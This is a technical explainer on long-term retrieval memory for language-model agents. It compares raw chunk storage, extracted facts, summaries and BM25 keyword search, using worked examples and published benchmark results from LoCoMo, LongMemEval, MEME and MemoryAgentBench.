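# Sparse, dense and graph retrieval as long-term memory for language-model agents

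## What retrieval memory is and how it is measured

Retrieval memory lets a language model use text from its past sessions. A program saves text from each session in a store outside the model. When a later question or task comes up, the program searches the store and gives the model a few passages along with the question. The general technique of fetching stored text that fits a question and giving it to a model to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. RAG is best known for searching documents such as manuals, case law and company files. The same method can serve as memory for an agent, a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code runner and has to recall earlier sessions.

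Agents need retrieval memory because the language models inside them are stateless. As *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a model works from its current input and carries no lasting state from one interaction to the next. It can use an earlier session only if something puts that session back into the input. An agent can include its whole history in every input until the history outgrows the context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can read at once.

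Agents can reach that limit quickly. For *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded web agents doing tasks on shopping, forum and IT-service sites. A history of roughly 500 runs came to about 115 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 230,000 per run. The model that answered questions about the history received at most 200,000 tokens per question, less than one average run.

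For shorter histories, giving the model the whole history without retrieval remains competitive with memory methods, and researchers use this as a long-context baseline. On questions that Wang and colleagues took from MemoryAgentBench, an earlier benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash reading the raw text ranked above all nine memory methods they tried. That comparison favors the baseline because the memory methods ran on a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2. When DeepSeek-V3.2 read the raw text, three of the nine methods ranked above it.

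### Six notes and four stages

Suppose an office assistant saved these six notes between March and June.

| Note | Date | Text |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | 3 March | Priya joined the Lisbon office as Tomás's manager. |
| N2 | 10 March | The build failed with error E-4471 because the disk was full. |
| N3 | 2 April | Tomás is allergic to peanuts. |
| N4 | 18 May | Priya moved to the Oslo office. |
| N5 | 1 June | We booked lunch at Satay House for Tomás and his manager. |
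| N6 | 9 June | The new release was reverted after the payment service crashed. |

An agent's memory store is everything it has saved, in whatever form. This one holds six chunks. A chunk is a short stretch of raw text that the system stores and retrieves as one unit. Real chunks are usually longer than these, perhaps a message with its reply or a few thousand tokens of conversation.

Getting from the store to an answer takes four stages, which *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls extraction, indexing, retrieval and answering. Plainer names are write, index, retrieve and read.

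Writing turns a session into entries. Each entry has a key, which is the text the system searches, and a value, which is the text it returns when the key matches. The two are often identical, and the sentence in N2 can serve as both. The key can also be a short phrase such as "disk full, build failure, E-4471", with the entire conversation of 10 March as the value. Several keys can lead to one value, so a long conversation can be found under each topic it covered.

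Indexing arranges the keys for searching. A flat index stores each key separately, while a graph index links them, most often as a knowledge graph, which has entities (people, places, things) as nodes and the relations between them as edges. A language model usually extracts the graph from the text. A relation written as subject, predicate, object is called a triple, and N1 yields two: (Priya, manages, Tomás) and (Priya, works in, Lisbon office).

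Retrieval scores the keys against the question and returns the values of the k best-matching keys, where k is commonly between 5 and 20. Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate and reorders the initial results. For example, the reranker in the RAW-RAG system from *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) scores each conversation window against the question and keeps the top 15.

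In the reading stage, a language model called the reader answers from the retrieved text. The reader can answer wrongly even when retrieval succeeds. In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o only the sessions that contained the evidence, and it still got 13% of the questions wrong. Telling it to write notes on each session before answering lowered its error rate to under 8%.

A system may write and index memories at the end of each session, then retrieve and read them every time the user sends a message. A slow, compute-heavy writing stage can therefore be acceptable where a slow search would not be.

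### How a history differs from a library

According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), RAG originally fetched outside knowledge for a single task, while agent memory changed over many turns and tasks. The distinction has since become less clear because both fields now use the same indexes and search methods. Many systems presented as memory are tested on question answering over long documents. These tests are weak evidence of how well a system works as memory, because an agent's history is a different kind of text from a document collection.

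Every session adds entries to an agent's memory store, whereas the owner of a library can index it once and leave it alone for months. Each new entry competes with the old ones for the same k places in the search results.

Agent memory is also repetitive. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2026) describes it as one coherent stream in which many passages are near duplicates. A search for the k most similar passages therefore tends to return nearly the same passage k times, and it can miss the small update the answer depends on. If the build had failed with E-4471 forty times and the assistant had noted the cause only once, all ten results of a top-ten search could easily be bare reports of the failure.

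According to *MemCode* (2026), pronouns and relative dates also make a memory hard to find once a system cuts it out of its conversation. N5 is a mild case because Priya is at that lunch, but her name is not in the note. People reveal facts in passing, too. Wu, Wang and colleagues built this into their test data. In one example, a user who has bought a new car asks for help with car insurance without announcing the purchase.

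Finally, a history contains contradictions, because the world changes and old entries stay. N1 places Priya in Lisbon and N4 places her in Oslo. Lisbon is now a superseded fact, a stored fact that a later one has replaced. Deleting N1 would be a mistake, because it is also the only note that names Tomás's manager. A document index rarely needs to handle this, but a memory system has to choose, for each new entry, whether to add it, update an old entry, delete one or do nothing. Hu, Wei and colleagues leave deletion out of their experiments, citing earlier work which argued that old memories can still be useful, for instance when a user mentions a former job.

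### Three questions for the six notes

Q1 is "What caused E-4471?" The answer is in N2, the only note that contains the string "E-4471". Sparse retrieval, also called lexical or keyword search, works best on questions like this because it ranks entries by the words they share with the question. BM25 is the standard ranking formula.

Q2 is "Why did we undo the rollout?" The answer is in N6, which uses "reverted" and "release" instead of "undo" and "rollout". The question and the note share no content words, so keyword search has nothing to match. Dense retrieval might still find the note because it ranks by the closeness of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

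Q3, "Which city does Tomás's manager work in now?", is a multi-hop question, meaning that its answer requires combining two or more separate memories. According to N1, the manager is Priya, and according to N4, Priya is in Oslo. N4 shares no content word with the question, while N1, N3 and N5 all mention Tomás, and N1 and N5 also mention his manager. A search that returns only the closest matches will therefore probably retrieve N1 without N4, and a reader who sees only N1 will answer "Lisbon" and have no reason to doubt it. The answer "Oslo" assumes that Priya still manages Tomás after her move, which nothing in the notes contradicts.

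Graph methods try to follow such links. Personalized PageRank scores every node by its connection to chosen nodes, using a random walk that keeps restarting at them. A walk from Tomás reaches Priya in one step and her offices in two, so Oslo gets a score even though the question doesn't mention it. Lisbon gets the same score, however, and only the dates can distinguish the two. Community summaries, which a model writes for densely linked parts of the graph, suit broad questions such as "What has been going on with Tomás's team?" better than they suit Q3.

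### Scoring the search and the answer

When someone has marked which memories a question needs, the search can be scored separately from the answer. Recall@k is the share of the needed memories found among the first k results. Suppose a search for Q3 returns N5, N1, N3 and N4, in that order. Recall@2 is 1/2, because only one of the two needed memories, N1, is among the first two results, and recall@4 is 1. Finding only N1 would lead to the wrong answer, Lisbon.

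Two further measures separate retrieval errors from reader errors. Coverage is the share of questions for which the retrieved text is sufficient to answer, and utilisation is the share of those questions that the reader answers correctly. If the retrieved text is sufficient for 80 questions out of 100 and the reader answers 72 of those correctly, coverage is 80% and utilisation is 90%. A better index would not fix the eight questions that the reader got wrong despite having sufficient text.

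Older work graded answers with F1, a measure of word overlap that averages the share of the answer's words found in the reference and the share of the reference's words found in the answer. If the reference is "7 May 2023", the correct answer "She went on 7 May 2023" scores 0.67 because half of its words are not in the reference. The wrong answer "8 May 2023" also scores 0.67. For this reason, newer papers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers as right or wrong. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025), for example, reports a judge's verdicts as the main result and F1 as an extra. F1 and judge scores are not comparable, even when both appear as percentages on the same benchmark.

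### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Most published results come from two benchmarks, both made up of chat conversations. They test whether a system can find, combine and update what people said, but not whether its memory helps an agent act.

LoCoMo came first. Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). They paired model-driven characters, gave each one a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events, had each pair talk over as many as 35 sessions, and had human annotators correct the results. The questions come in five types: single-hop, multi-hop, temporal, commonsense or world knowledge, and adversarial. Papers report different sizes for LoCoMo, partly because the first release had 50 conversations and many evaluations now use only ten. *ContextFact* (2026) uses a typical version, which drops the adversarial questions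 and keeps 1,540, of which 841 are single-hop, 321 temporal, 282 multi-hop and 96 open-domain (the world-knowledge type).

One temporal question is "When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group?" The expected answer is 7 May 2023, and the evidence is in a session dated 8 May. A system that stores Caroline's sentence without the session's date loses the answer at the writing stage. The conversations average between 9,000 and 18,000 tokens, depending on who counted, so a current model can read a whole one at once. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) put the share of wrong entries in the answer key at 6.4%.

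LongMemEval, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, models a user talking to an assistant. It has 500 questions, each with its own history. A history has about 115,000 tokens in roughly 50 sessions in the S version, and about 1.5 million tokens in 500 sessions in the M version. Human experts wrote or rewrote the questions, keeping about one in twenty of the drafts that language models proposed. They split each answer into evidence statements, and a model then worked each statement into a simulated conversation about something else. Unrelated chats, half simulated and half from public collections, fill the rest of the history.

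| LongMemEval question type | Questions | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Single-session, user | 70 | Recall something the user said |
| Single-session, assistant | 56 | Recall something the assistant said |
| Single-session, preference | 30 | Use a known preference in a reply |
| Multi-session | 133 | Combine facts from two or more sessions |
| Temporal reasoning | 133 | Work with dates and the order of events |
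| Knowledge update | 78 | Give the current fact after a change |

A seventh type overlaps with these six. The experts wrote a false premise into 30 of the 500 questions, and the right response is to say that the history does not contain the answer.

The company Vectorize's viewer of results on the benchmark includes a knowledge-update question, "How many tops have I bought from H&M so far?", that closely resembles Q3. The user mentions three in August 2023 and five by the end of September. The correct answer is five, but an agent whose search finds only the August conversation will confidently answer three.

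GPT-4o grades the answers, with separate instructions for different question types. On temporal questions it accepts a count of days that is off by one. On knowledge-update questions it accepts an answer that includes the old fact if it also gives the new one, so "she was in Lisbon and is now in Oslo" would pass. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human experts on 30 questions of each type, and the verdicts agreed on 98% of one model's answers and 97% of another's. Agreement was lowest, at 90%, on some of the preference and false-premise questions, where a good answer can take many forms. Because the experts also marked where each piece of evidence appears, LongMemEval can report recall@k as well as GPT-4o's verdicts.

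## Deciding what to store: raw history, extracted facts or summaries

A memory system's designer has to decide what to store before deciding how to search it. The simplest choice is to save the raw conversation in chunks. The alternative is derived memory, in which a language model condenses each session into a list of facts or a summary. Many systems keep the raw text and add facts or summaries that make it easier to find.

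| What the system stores | Possible entry for N1 | Model calls at writing time | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | The note itself, with its date | None | Nothing, though the search may miss it |
| Extracted facts | "Priya works in the Lisbon office" | One or more per session | Anything the model did not turn into a fact |
| Summaries | "Priya started in Lisbon" | One per session | Most details |
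| Mixture | The note itself, with facts as extra keys | One or more per session | Nothing, if the reader gets the note |

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) built and compared plain versions of raw, fact and summary storage in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*. In their fact version, which copies the memory system Mem0, a model extracts self-contained statements from each session. The model then compares each statement with similar old ones and either adds it, uses it to update an old one or does nothing. The extraction prompt includes the warning that "missing a fact means it's lost forever".

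Processing a history before storing it can take many model calls. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed six published systems on the histories of LongMemEval-S. LightMem, the quickest, made about 109 calls and took six minutes per history. A-Mem, which writes notes and links them to each other, made 988 calls and took more than three and a half hours. Storing the raw text required no model calls.

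### What extraction can do to N1 and N5

Suppose the assistant extracts facts from each note on the day it arrives. From N1 a model could reasonably write "Priya works in the Lisbon office". That is true, but it omits the only statement in the notes about who manages Tomás. From N5 the model could write "Lunch at Satay House for Tomás", because the manager isn't named in the 1 June session and the prompt requires facts that make sense on their own. When N4 arrives, the model changes Priya's office from Lisbon to Oslo. Every stored fact is now correct, but none connects Tomás to Priya, so no search method can find the answer to Q3 in the store.

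A more careful model would write "Priya is Tomás's manager in the Lisbon office". On 18 May, an update can replace that whole entry with "Priya works in the Oslo office", which loses the fact that she is Tomás's manager. With N5, the model could also guess the missing name. If Tomás had changed managers by June, the guess would put a false fact in the store. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) covers such errors, in which a model combines true facts into a claim that the history does not support. Checking each memory before storing it can catch some of them, but a strict checker also rejects valid memories.

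The restaurant's name in N5 is also worth keeping, because satay usually comes with peanut sauce and N3 records that Tomás is allergic to peanuts. A summary such as "arranged a team lunch" would lose the name and with it any chance of spotting the problem. Nobody had asked about allergies on 1 June, so there was no sign then that the name mattered. According to *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), later questions often depend on such minor details, including exact values, negations, units, dates and rejected options.

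Rewriting a user's statement for storage can remove information carried by its tense. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) gave three models pairs of statements that differed only in tense, such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "am working" to "works", which removes the hint that the job may be temporary, and left the other statement as it was. It never did the reverse. When GLM-5.2 read the notes, it acted without asking the user on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Other models that read the notes showed a smaller gap, no gap or the opposite one, so the effect of this well-established loss is still unclear.

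Compressing a whole store loses much more information. *KV-LTM* (2026) cites an audit in which compressing 2,000 stored facts about 37-fold in a single pass made 60% of them unrecoverable.

### Raw text against facts and summaries

Wu and colleagues compared these options on the 1.5-million-token version of LongMemEval. Splitting sessions into rounds, each with one user message and the reply, improved GPT-4o's answers. Replacing the text with summaries or facts made answers worse, except on multi-session questions, where facts consistently helped. They suggest that extraction puts the same kind of information from many sessions into one simple format, which makes it easier to find and combine.

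Yuan and colleagues tested each of their three kinds of storage with each of three kinds of search on LoCoMo. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when GPT-5-mini answered each question from five retrieved entries.

| Stored text | Embedding search | BM25 | Both, then a reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks of three turns | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
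| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Raw chunks did best in two of the three columns, and summaries did best under BM25, perhaps because a summary puts more of a session's vocabulary into one entry. Yuan and colleagues report that the storage choice changes results by 3 to 8 points, but the difference in the BM25 column is 13 points. Five facts contain much less text than five chunks, so raw chunks may have done better than facts partly because the reader saw more text.

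*KV-LTM* also cites a better-controlled comparison, by a single researcher, that changed only the stored text and kept the model, retriever, reranker and judge the same. Raw chunks scored 67.4% on LongMemEval-S, and extracted material scored 45.4%. On three of LoCoMo's question types, raw chunks scored 43.9% and extracted material 28.0%.

### RAW-RAG

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao et al.) tests raw storage on a much larger scale. Its system, RAW-RAG, doesn't use a model to extract, summarize or update anything. It writes out the date, speaker and text of every message, splits the result into 256-token windows that overlap by 32 tokens, and embeds each window. For each question, it retrieves the 128 windows with the closest embeddings, and a reranker selects 15 of them for the reader model. On most of the benchmarks, it expands those 15 windows to the complete messages they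 came from.

Bao and colleagues compared RAW-RAG with twelve memory systems on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and two other benchmarks. MEME has 100 histories in which facts change, with questions before and after the change. MemoryAgentBench feeds in a long text piece by piece and tests whether a system can find facts, learn from examples in the text, understand a long story and resolve conflicts between facts. The table gives scores in percent.

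| Benchmark and reader | RAW-RAG | Best other memory system | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | 89.1 | 88.1 (MemMachine) | 72.3 |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 93.7 | 93.1 (EverMemOS) | 80.6 |
| LongMemEval, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.5 | 87.4 (Memora) | 65.6 |
| MEME, GPT-4o-mini | 39.3 | 37.1 (MemMachine) | 29.3 |
| MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.2 | 44.7 (MemMachine) | 63.2 |
| MemoryAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 43.8 (Memora) | too long |
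| MemoryAgentBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.4 | 47.9 (Memora) | too long |

RAW-RAG ranked first among the memory systems in six of the seven settings, but some of those wins are effectively ties. Its lead on LongMemEval is 0.13 points, less than one question in 500. On LoCoMo, 93.7% is about the highest score a system could get by answering correctly, since penfieldlabs found errors in 6.4% of the answer key. The lead is large only on MemoryAgentBench. Even a tie counts against the more elaborate systems, because RAW-RAG skips all the processing they do when storing memories.

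Earlier papers had found raw retrieval weak, and Bao and colleagues think poor baselines are part of the reason. In one of the 14 evaluations they reviewed, the baseline used chunks of 4,096 tokens and scored 30.2% on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini. Another baseline retrieved at most two chunks and scored 61.0%. RAW-RAG scored 85.8% with the same reader model and a similar instruction to answer briefly. Nobody has rerun the old baselines with better settings, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from chunk size and the number of chunks retrieved.

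On MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 20 points higher with the full history than with RAW-RAG. The scores were about the same for recalling a single value or tracing one value's changes. But when a question asked for several values at once, the model scored 59% with the full history and 21% with RAW-RAG. When the answer depended on a rule and on another fact that had changed, the scores were 48% and 4%. No memory system scored above 10% on that last group of questions, which are multi-hop, like Q3. MEME's histories are short enough for a model to read whole, and a capable model does better that way than with retrieval. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, did better with RAW-RAG.

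LoCoMo, LongMemEval and the other two benchmarks all test question answering over recorded text, so none of these results shows whether raw memory helps an agent act.

Bao and colleagues then varied RAW-RAG's settings on MemoryAgentBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader.

| Change to RAW-RAG | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (256-token windows, best 15) | 48.3 | |
| No reranker | 44.4 | −3.9 |
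| 128-token windows | 48.1 | −0.2 |
| 1,024-token windows | 48.0 | −0.3 |
| Reader gets 1 window | 36.6 | −11.7 |
| Reader gets 5 windows | 47.1 | −1.2 |
| Reader gets 60 windows | 47.9 | −0.4 |
| Reader gets 120 windows | 33.7 | −14.6 |
| Extracted facts replace the windows | 28.7 | −19.6 |
| Each window gains a summary | 42.5 | −5.8 |
| Search follows links between windows | 42.5 | −5.8 |

In the facts version, a model wrote up to six facts per window, each at most 28 words long, and the reader never saw the window. The biggest drop, from 47.7% to 15.4%, was on questions about learning from examples. Many of these give the reader labeled examples and ask for the label of a new one, and extraction can break up the examples. Fifteen facts also contain far less text than fifteen windows. The 19.6-point difference therefore reflects changes in format and length as well as lost information.

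The summary and graph versions both kept the raw text, but neither improved on plain RAW-RAG overall. In the graph version, a model linked related windows, and the search added the neighbors of its 32 best matches before reranking. Nearly all the loss in both versions came from the conflict questions, where scores fell from 46% to about 27%. On the other three abilities, they averaged a little over one point below plain RAW-RAG. The three additions used between 22 and 109 million tokens in model calls on 11 of the benchmark's 14 sources.

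### Lost when writing or missed when searching

To find out why raw text did well, Bao and colleagues measured coverage and utilisation. On MemoryAgentBench, RAW-RAG's retrieved text was sufficient for 45.3% of questions, against 40.0% for Mem0 and 19.1% for MemU. Utilisation varied much less, from 80.0% to 89.7%, and RAW-RAG's was in the middle at 84.4%, so its advantage there came from giving the reader the evidence more often. On MEME it again had the highest coverage, 76.4%, but its utilisation was only 73.8%. MemMachine covered fewer questions but got more right, 691 against 669.

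To be sufficient, retrieved text sometimes has to include more than the answer, just as Q3 needs N1 as well as N4. Bao and colleagues use "result coverage" for retrieving the answer itself and "path coverage" for retrieving everything needed to derive it. They measured both on MEME questions about changing or dependent values. RAW-RAG retrieved the answer for 91% of questions and MemOS for 88%. When it retrieved the answer, RAW-RAG also retrieved the complete path 62% of the time, compared with 24% for MemOS.

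A missing path could still be in the store. To check, Bao and colleagues replaced each system's search on MEME with a program that had access to the correct answer and picked the best entries from everything the system had stored, up to 5,000 tokens. When they ran the program on the original sessions that contained the evidence, the reader, GPT-4o-mini, scored 61.6%.

| System | Score with its own search | Score with answer-guided search |
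|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 39.3 | 57.5 |
| MemMachine | 37.1 | 57.5 |
| EverMemOS | 21.6 | 51.6 |
| EMem | 33.8 | 48.4 |
| MemOS | 30.2 | 45.1 |
| Mem0 | 27.8 | 32.3 |
| MemU | 19.9 | 31.1 |

RAW-RAG and MemMachine, which both keep the conversation text, scored within about 4 points of the original sessions. RAW-RAG discards nothing, so its remaining gap must come from how it selects and arranges the text. The gaps for Mem0 and MemU are about 30 points, far too large for selection and arrangement to explain. Even with a search that had access to the answers, both scored lower than RAW-RAG with its ordinary search, and lifting the 5,000-token limit did not close the gaps. A better search cannot recover information discarded at the writing stage.

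Other tests mostly agree, though they also find substantial problems with search. On BEAM-100K, another benchmark of long conversations, Zhou and colleagues gave the reader exactly the entries that held the evidence. Four of their six systems still scored well below raw turns. MemoryBank, which stores the original exchanges next to its summaries, and A-Mem came close. With ordinary search, both fell more than 20 points short of that level, and raw turns fell about as far. *WhenLoss* (2026) compares writing and retrieval losses for six baselines on LongMemEval and attributes the larger loss to writing for most of them. Yuan and colleagues concluded instead that most failures are retrieval failures, but they count an answer missing from the store as a retrieval failure, so their figures cannot separate writing losses from retrieval losses.

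### When facts and summaries are worth the cost

Derived memory is shorter than raw history. On LongMemEval-S, Zhou and colleagues measured about 700 tokens per answer for LightMem and 1,800 for raw turns, although LightMem was 14 points less accurate. RAW-RAG gave its reader about 11,400 tokens of evidence per question, which was more than it needed. When Bao and colleagues capped the evidence at 5,000 tokens by no longer widening the windows to full messages, the LongMemEval score rose from 87.5% to 89.2% and the MEME score fell by about one point.

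Facts do better when the token budget is very tight or the reader is weak. With Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reader, derived memory beat raw text on LongMemEval-S at every budget Zhou and colleagues tried, from 200 to 2,000 tokens. With larger readers, it won only at 200 tokens. On BEAM-100K, raw text did better in almost every case, even with the small reader. Derived memory's most consistent gain was on questions the history cannot answer, where the best derived system beat the best raw one by 7 points on LongMemEval-S and 15 on BEAM-100K, though each benchmark has only 30 or 40 such questions.

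User profiles may also help. PersonaMem-v2 tests whether an assistant's replies suit a particular user. The two highest-scoring systems on it, EverMemOS (53.3%) and MemOS (50.7%), both keep profiles, while RAW-RAG came third with 49.6%. But two other systems that keep profiles scored about 40% or less.

For agents that depend on addresses, configurations or schedules, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends a memory that overwrites old values, because raw retrieval returns old and new ones together. In the same experiments, however, swapping one extraction implementation for another changed a score by 60 points in one domain, so extraction results can depend heavily on the implementation.

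Some builders cannot keep raw logs, or can keep them only for a limited time. A log grows with every session and contains whatever the user typed, including things they would not want stored. If a contract allows transcripts to be kept for only 30 days, the agent can remember older information only if a model extracted it before the transcript was deleted. Extracted facts are personal data too, but there is less to protect and delete.

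### Chunk size and keys

Builders who keep raw text still have to choose how to split it. RAW-RAG's score barely changed between 128 and 1,024 tokens per window, but it retrieves 128 candidates and reranks them. Zhou and colleagues retrieved only ten entries per question, without a reranker. On LongMemEval-S, with the stronger of their two embedding models, single turns scored 78.0% and pairs of a user message and its reply scored 63.8%. With the weaker model, both scored about 63%. Chunk size probably matters most when the search returns few results and doesn't rerank them.

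Small chunks also separate phrases such as "his manager" in N5 from the messages that explain them, so a system can search small chunks and then give the reader the neighboring chunks too.

The choice of key also affects retrieval and answer accuracy. Wu and colleagues stored each round as the value and tried different keys for it. Recall@5 was 0.58 with the round itself as the key, 0.53 with only the extracted facts, and 0.64 with both. With ten retrieved rounds, using both instead of the round alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 67% to 72%. Poor extraction does little damage when the key includes both. If the model misses the manager in N1, the question can still match the note itself, and the reader still gets all of it.

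Other systems use facts as pointers. In *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), each extracted fact links to the dialogue it came from. *HyperMem* (2026) adds keywords and the kinds of question a fact is likely to answer, so an entry for N1 could include "Who is Tomás's manager?", which is close to the wording of Q3. But good keys are not enough on their own. HyperMem scored 61.8% on LongMemEval-S in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, 16 points below raw turns.

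### Building the memory when the question arrives

A system can also store the raw text and postpone extraction until a question arrives. *LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores messages word for word and does no other processing at writing time. For each question, it runs an embedding search and a BM25 search, merges the results, and keeps 50 messages after reranking. It adds the two messages before and after each one and divides the result into windows of at most eight messages. A small model processes the windows in parallel, dropping irrelevant messages and shortening the rest to what bears on the question. The reader model then gets the remaining text in date order.

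For Q3, the small model should keep "Priya is Tomás's manager" from N1 and "Priya moved to Oslo" from N4, and drop the disk error. It can make this choice because it is given the question, whereas at writing time no model could have predicted that the manager would matter more than the Lisbon office.

Yu and colleagues trained the small 4-billion-parameter model on examples from a larger model, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for keeping the labeled evidence and for faithful, useful rewriting. On 100 LongMemEval questions, the system scored 85% and gave the reader an average of 213 tokens. Plain retrieval of 50 messages scored 75% with about 14,600 tokens, and StructMem, the best system that builds its memory in advance, scored 82% with about 4,500. Using Qwen3-32B to shorten the messages instead raised the score to 93%, with 1,041 tokens.

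The lead over StructMem is three questions, and the small model had trained on other questions from the same benchmark. On LoCoMo, which it had not trained on, it scored 68%, while plain retrieval of 20 messages scored 67%. The main gain there is that the reader gets a shorter text.

Because the work now happens while the user waits, an answer took 41 seconds on average, longer than with the systems that build their memory in advance. Shortening still loses information, and it caused 13 of the small model's 15 confirmed errors on LongMemEval, often by leaving out a minor detail that mattered only in combination with other sessions. Working from the same stored messages, Qwen3-32B made seven errors on the same questions.

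## Keyword search with BM25

Keyword search works on stores of raw notes, extracted facts or both, and building its index takes no model calls. The standard formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s and is still the usual baseline for newer methods.

### The inverted index

An inverted index resembles the index at the back of a book. For every word in the store, it has a posting list, which records the entries that contain the word and how often it appears in each. Here are five of the posting lists for the six notes.

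| Word | Notes that contain it |
|---|---|
| E-4471 | N2 |
| manager | N1, N5 |
| office | N1, N4 |
| Priya | N1, N4 |
| Tomás | N1, N3, N5 |

To answer a question, the program fetches the lists for the question's words, scores the entries on them and sorts the results. It never looks at an entry that shares no word with the question, so it can skip most of a large store. When a new note arrives, the program adds it to the lists for the words it contains. In *AgentIR*, a paper on a search engine for agent memory, Yuan, Zhang and Nazarian (2026) report that a keyword search takes 0.4 milliseconds and an embedding search about 52. They count 5 to 20 lookups per agent step, and 20 in a row would take 8 milliseconds with keywords and about a second with embeddings.

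### The formula

Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, start from the idea that a search engine should rank documents by how likely each one is to be relevant. They assume that, within the relevant documents and within the irrelevant ones, words occur independently of each other. Real words don't behave like that, as the authors admit, but the assumption works well in practice and reduces the score to a sum over the question's words:

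score = sum of w × f / (f + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the entry, L is the entry's length in words, A is the average length of all entries, and w is a weight for the word's rarity. The builder sets the constants k1 and b.

The rarity weight depends on the number of entries in the store, N, and the number that contain the word, n:

w = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

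Among the six notes, "E-4471" occurs in one and weighs 1.54, "manager" occurs in two and weighs 1.03, and "Tomás" occurs in three and weighs 0.69. Robertson and Zaragoza's version leaves out the "1 +", so "Tomás" would weigh zero because it occurs in half of the notes, and a word in four of the six would lower the score of every note that contained it. One person's history can easily mention the same colleague in half its entries, so a memory system should use the version with the 1.

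The fraction after w controls how much repetition counts. In an entry of average length, with k1 at 1.5, it is 0.40 for one occurrence of a word, 0.57 for two and 0.87 for ten, and it never reaches 1. Robertson and Zaragoza call this saturation. They reason that repetition is only a sign that a document is about the word's topic, and once that is fairly certain, further repetitions add little. A log that contains "timeout" 200 times therefore scores only slightly higher for that word than one that contains it ten times. A higher k1 makes later repetitions count for more.

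Dividing word counts by document length makes sense when a document is long because it is wordy, but not when it is long because it covers more material. BM25's length correction is a compromise between these two cases. The parameter b controls its strength, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction).

The theory does not fix either constant. Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of b between 0.5 and 0.8 and of k1 between 1.2 and 2 worked well in experiments, though the best values vary with the documents and queries. In a store of one-line notes, words rarely repeat within a note, so both constants mostly affect how much higher a short note scores than a long one.

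### The three questions

Without function words such as "the", "was" and "his", N1, N2, N5 and N6 have six words each, N4 has four and N3 has three. With k1 = 1.5 and b = 0.75, a word that occurs once adds 0.37 of its weight to the score of a six-word note and 0.49 to that of N3.

| Note | Q1: What caused E-4471? | Q2: Why did we undo the rollout? | Q3: Which city does Tomás's manager work in now? |
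|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (Priya, Lisbon, Tomás's manager) | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| N2 (E-4471, disk full) | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| N3 (Tomás, peanuts) | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| N4 (Priya, Oslo) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N5 (lunch, Tomás and his manager) | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| N6 (release reverted) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Q1, no note contains "caused" and only N2 contains "E-4471", so N2 is the only result, with a score of 1.54 × 0.37. For Q3, N1 and N5 both contain "Tomás" and "manager", so they tie at the top, and N3 follows because it contains "Tomás". N4, the only note that contains "Oslo", scores zero. Requesting more results would not return N4, because it is on none of the lists the program fetched.

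BM25 scores every note zero for Q2, so the program can detect that the search failed and try other words. By contrast, an embedding search always has a nearest entry to return, however poor the match.

### Where keyword search suits an agent

An agent's log contains many strings that have to match exactly, such as error codes, file paths, ticket numbers, people's names and commands. These are often the rarest words in the store, so BM25 gives them the most weight. If the history grew to 1,000 notes and only one contained "E-4471", the code's weight would rise from 1.54 to 6.50.

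The memory system in *KITE* (2026) uses a model to extract entries from each conversation and keeps posting lists for the topics, people, places and events in them. A separate keyword search catches rare names and numbers that the extraction dropped. On LoCoMo, the system scored 93.5% with the keyword search and 89.5% without it.

BM25 can also do well on specialized text whose passages look much alike. On one of the two collections of patent passages in *FormBench* (2026), it scored 0.375 on a 0-to-1 measure of how near the top the right passages were ranked, while the best embedding model without special training scored 0.232. But the test favors BM25, because a model generated the queries from the passages and reused some of their words.

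People can also check the results. For example, a debugging screen can show that N1's score of 0.64 for Q3 consists of 0.38 from "manager" and 0.26 from "Tomás".

### Where it fails as a history grows

BM25 fails when a query and a note express the same thing in different words, as Q2 shows. It can also miss notes that use pronouns instead of names. A search for "Priya" misses N5, which doesn't name her, and nothing in the results shows that a note is missing.

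A name that identifies the right notes in a small store may not do so in a larger one. Suppose 500 of a store's 1,000 notes mention Tomás. Someone asks "When is Tomás's birthday?", and the only relevant note reads "Tomás turns 40 on Friday". All 500 notes match on the name and none on "birthday", so BM25 ranks notes higher if they are short or repeat his name often. The right note may rank well because it is short, but many others will be just as short.
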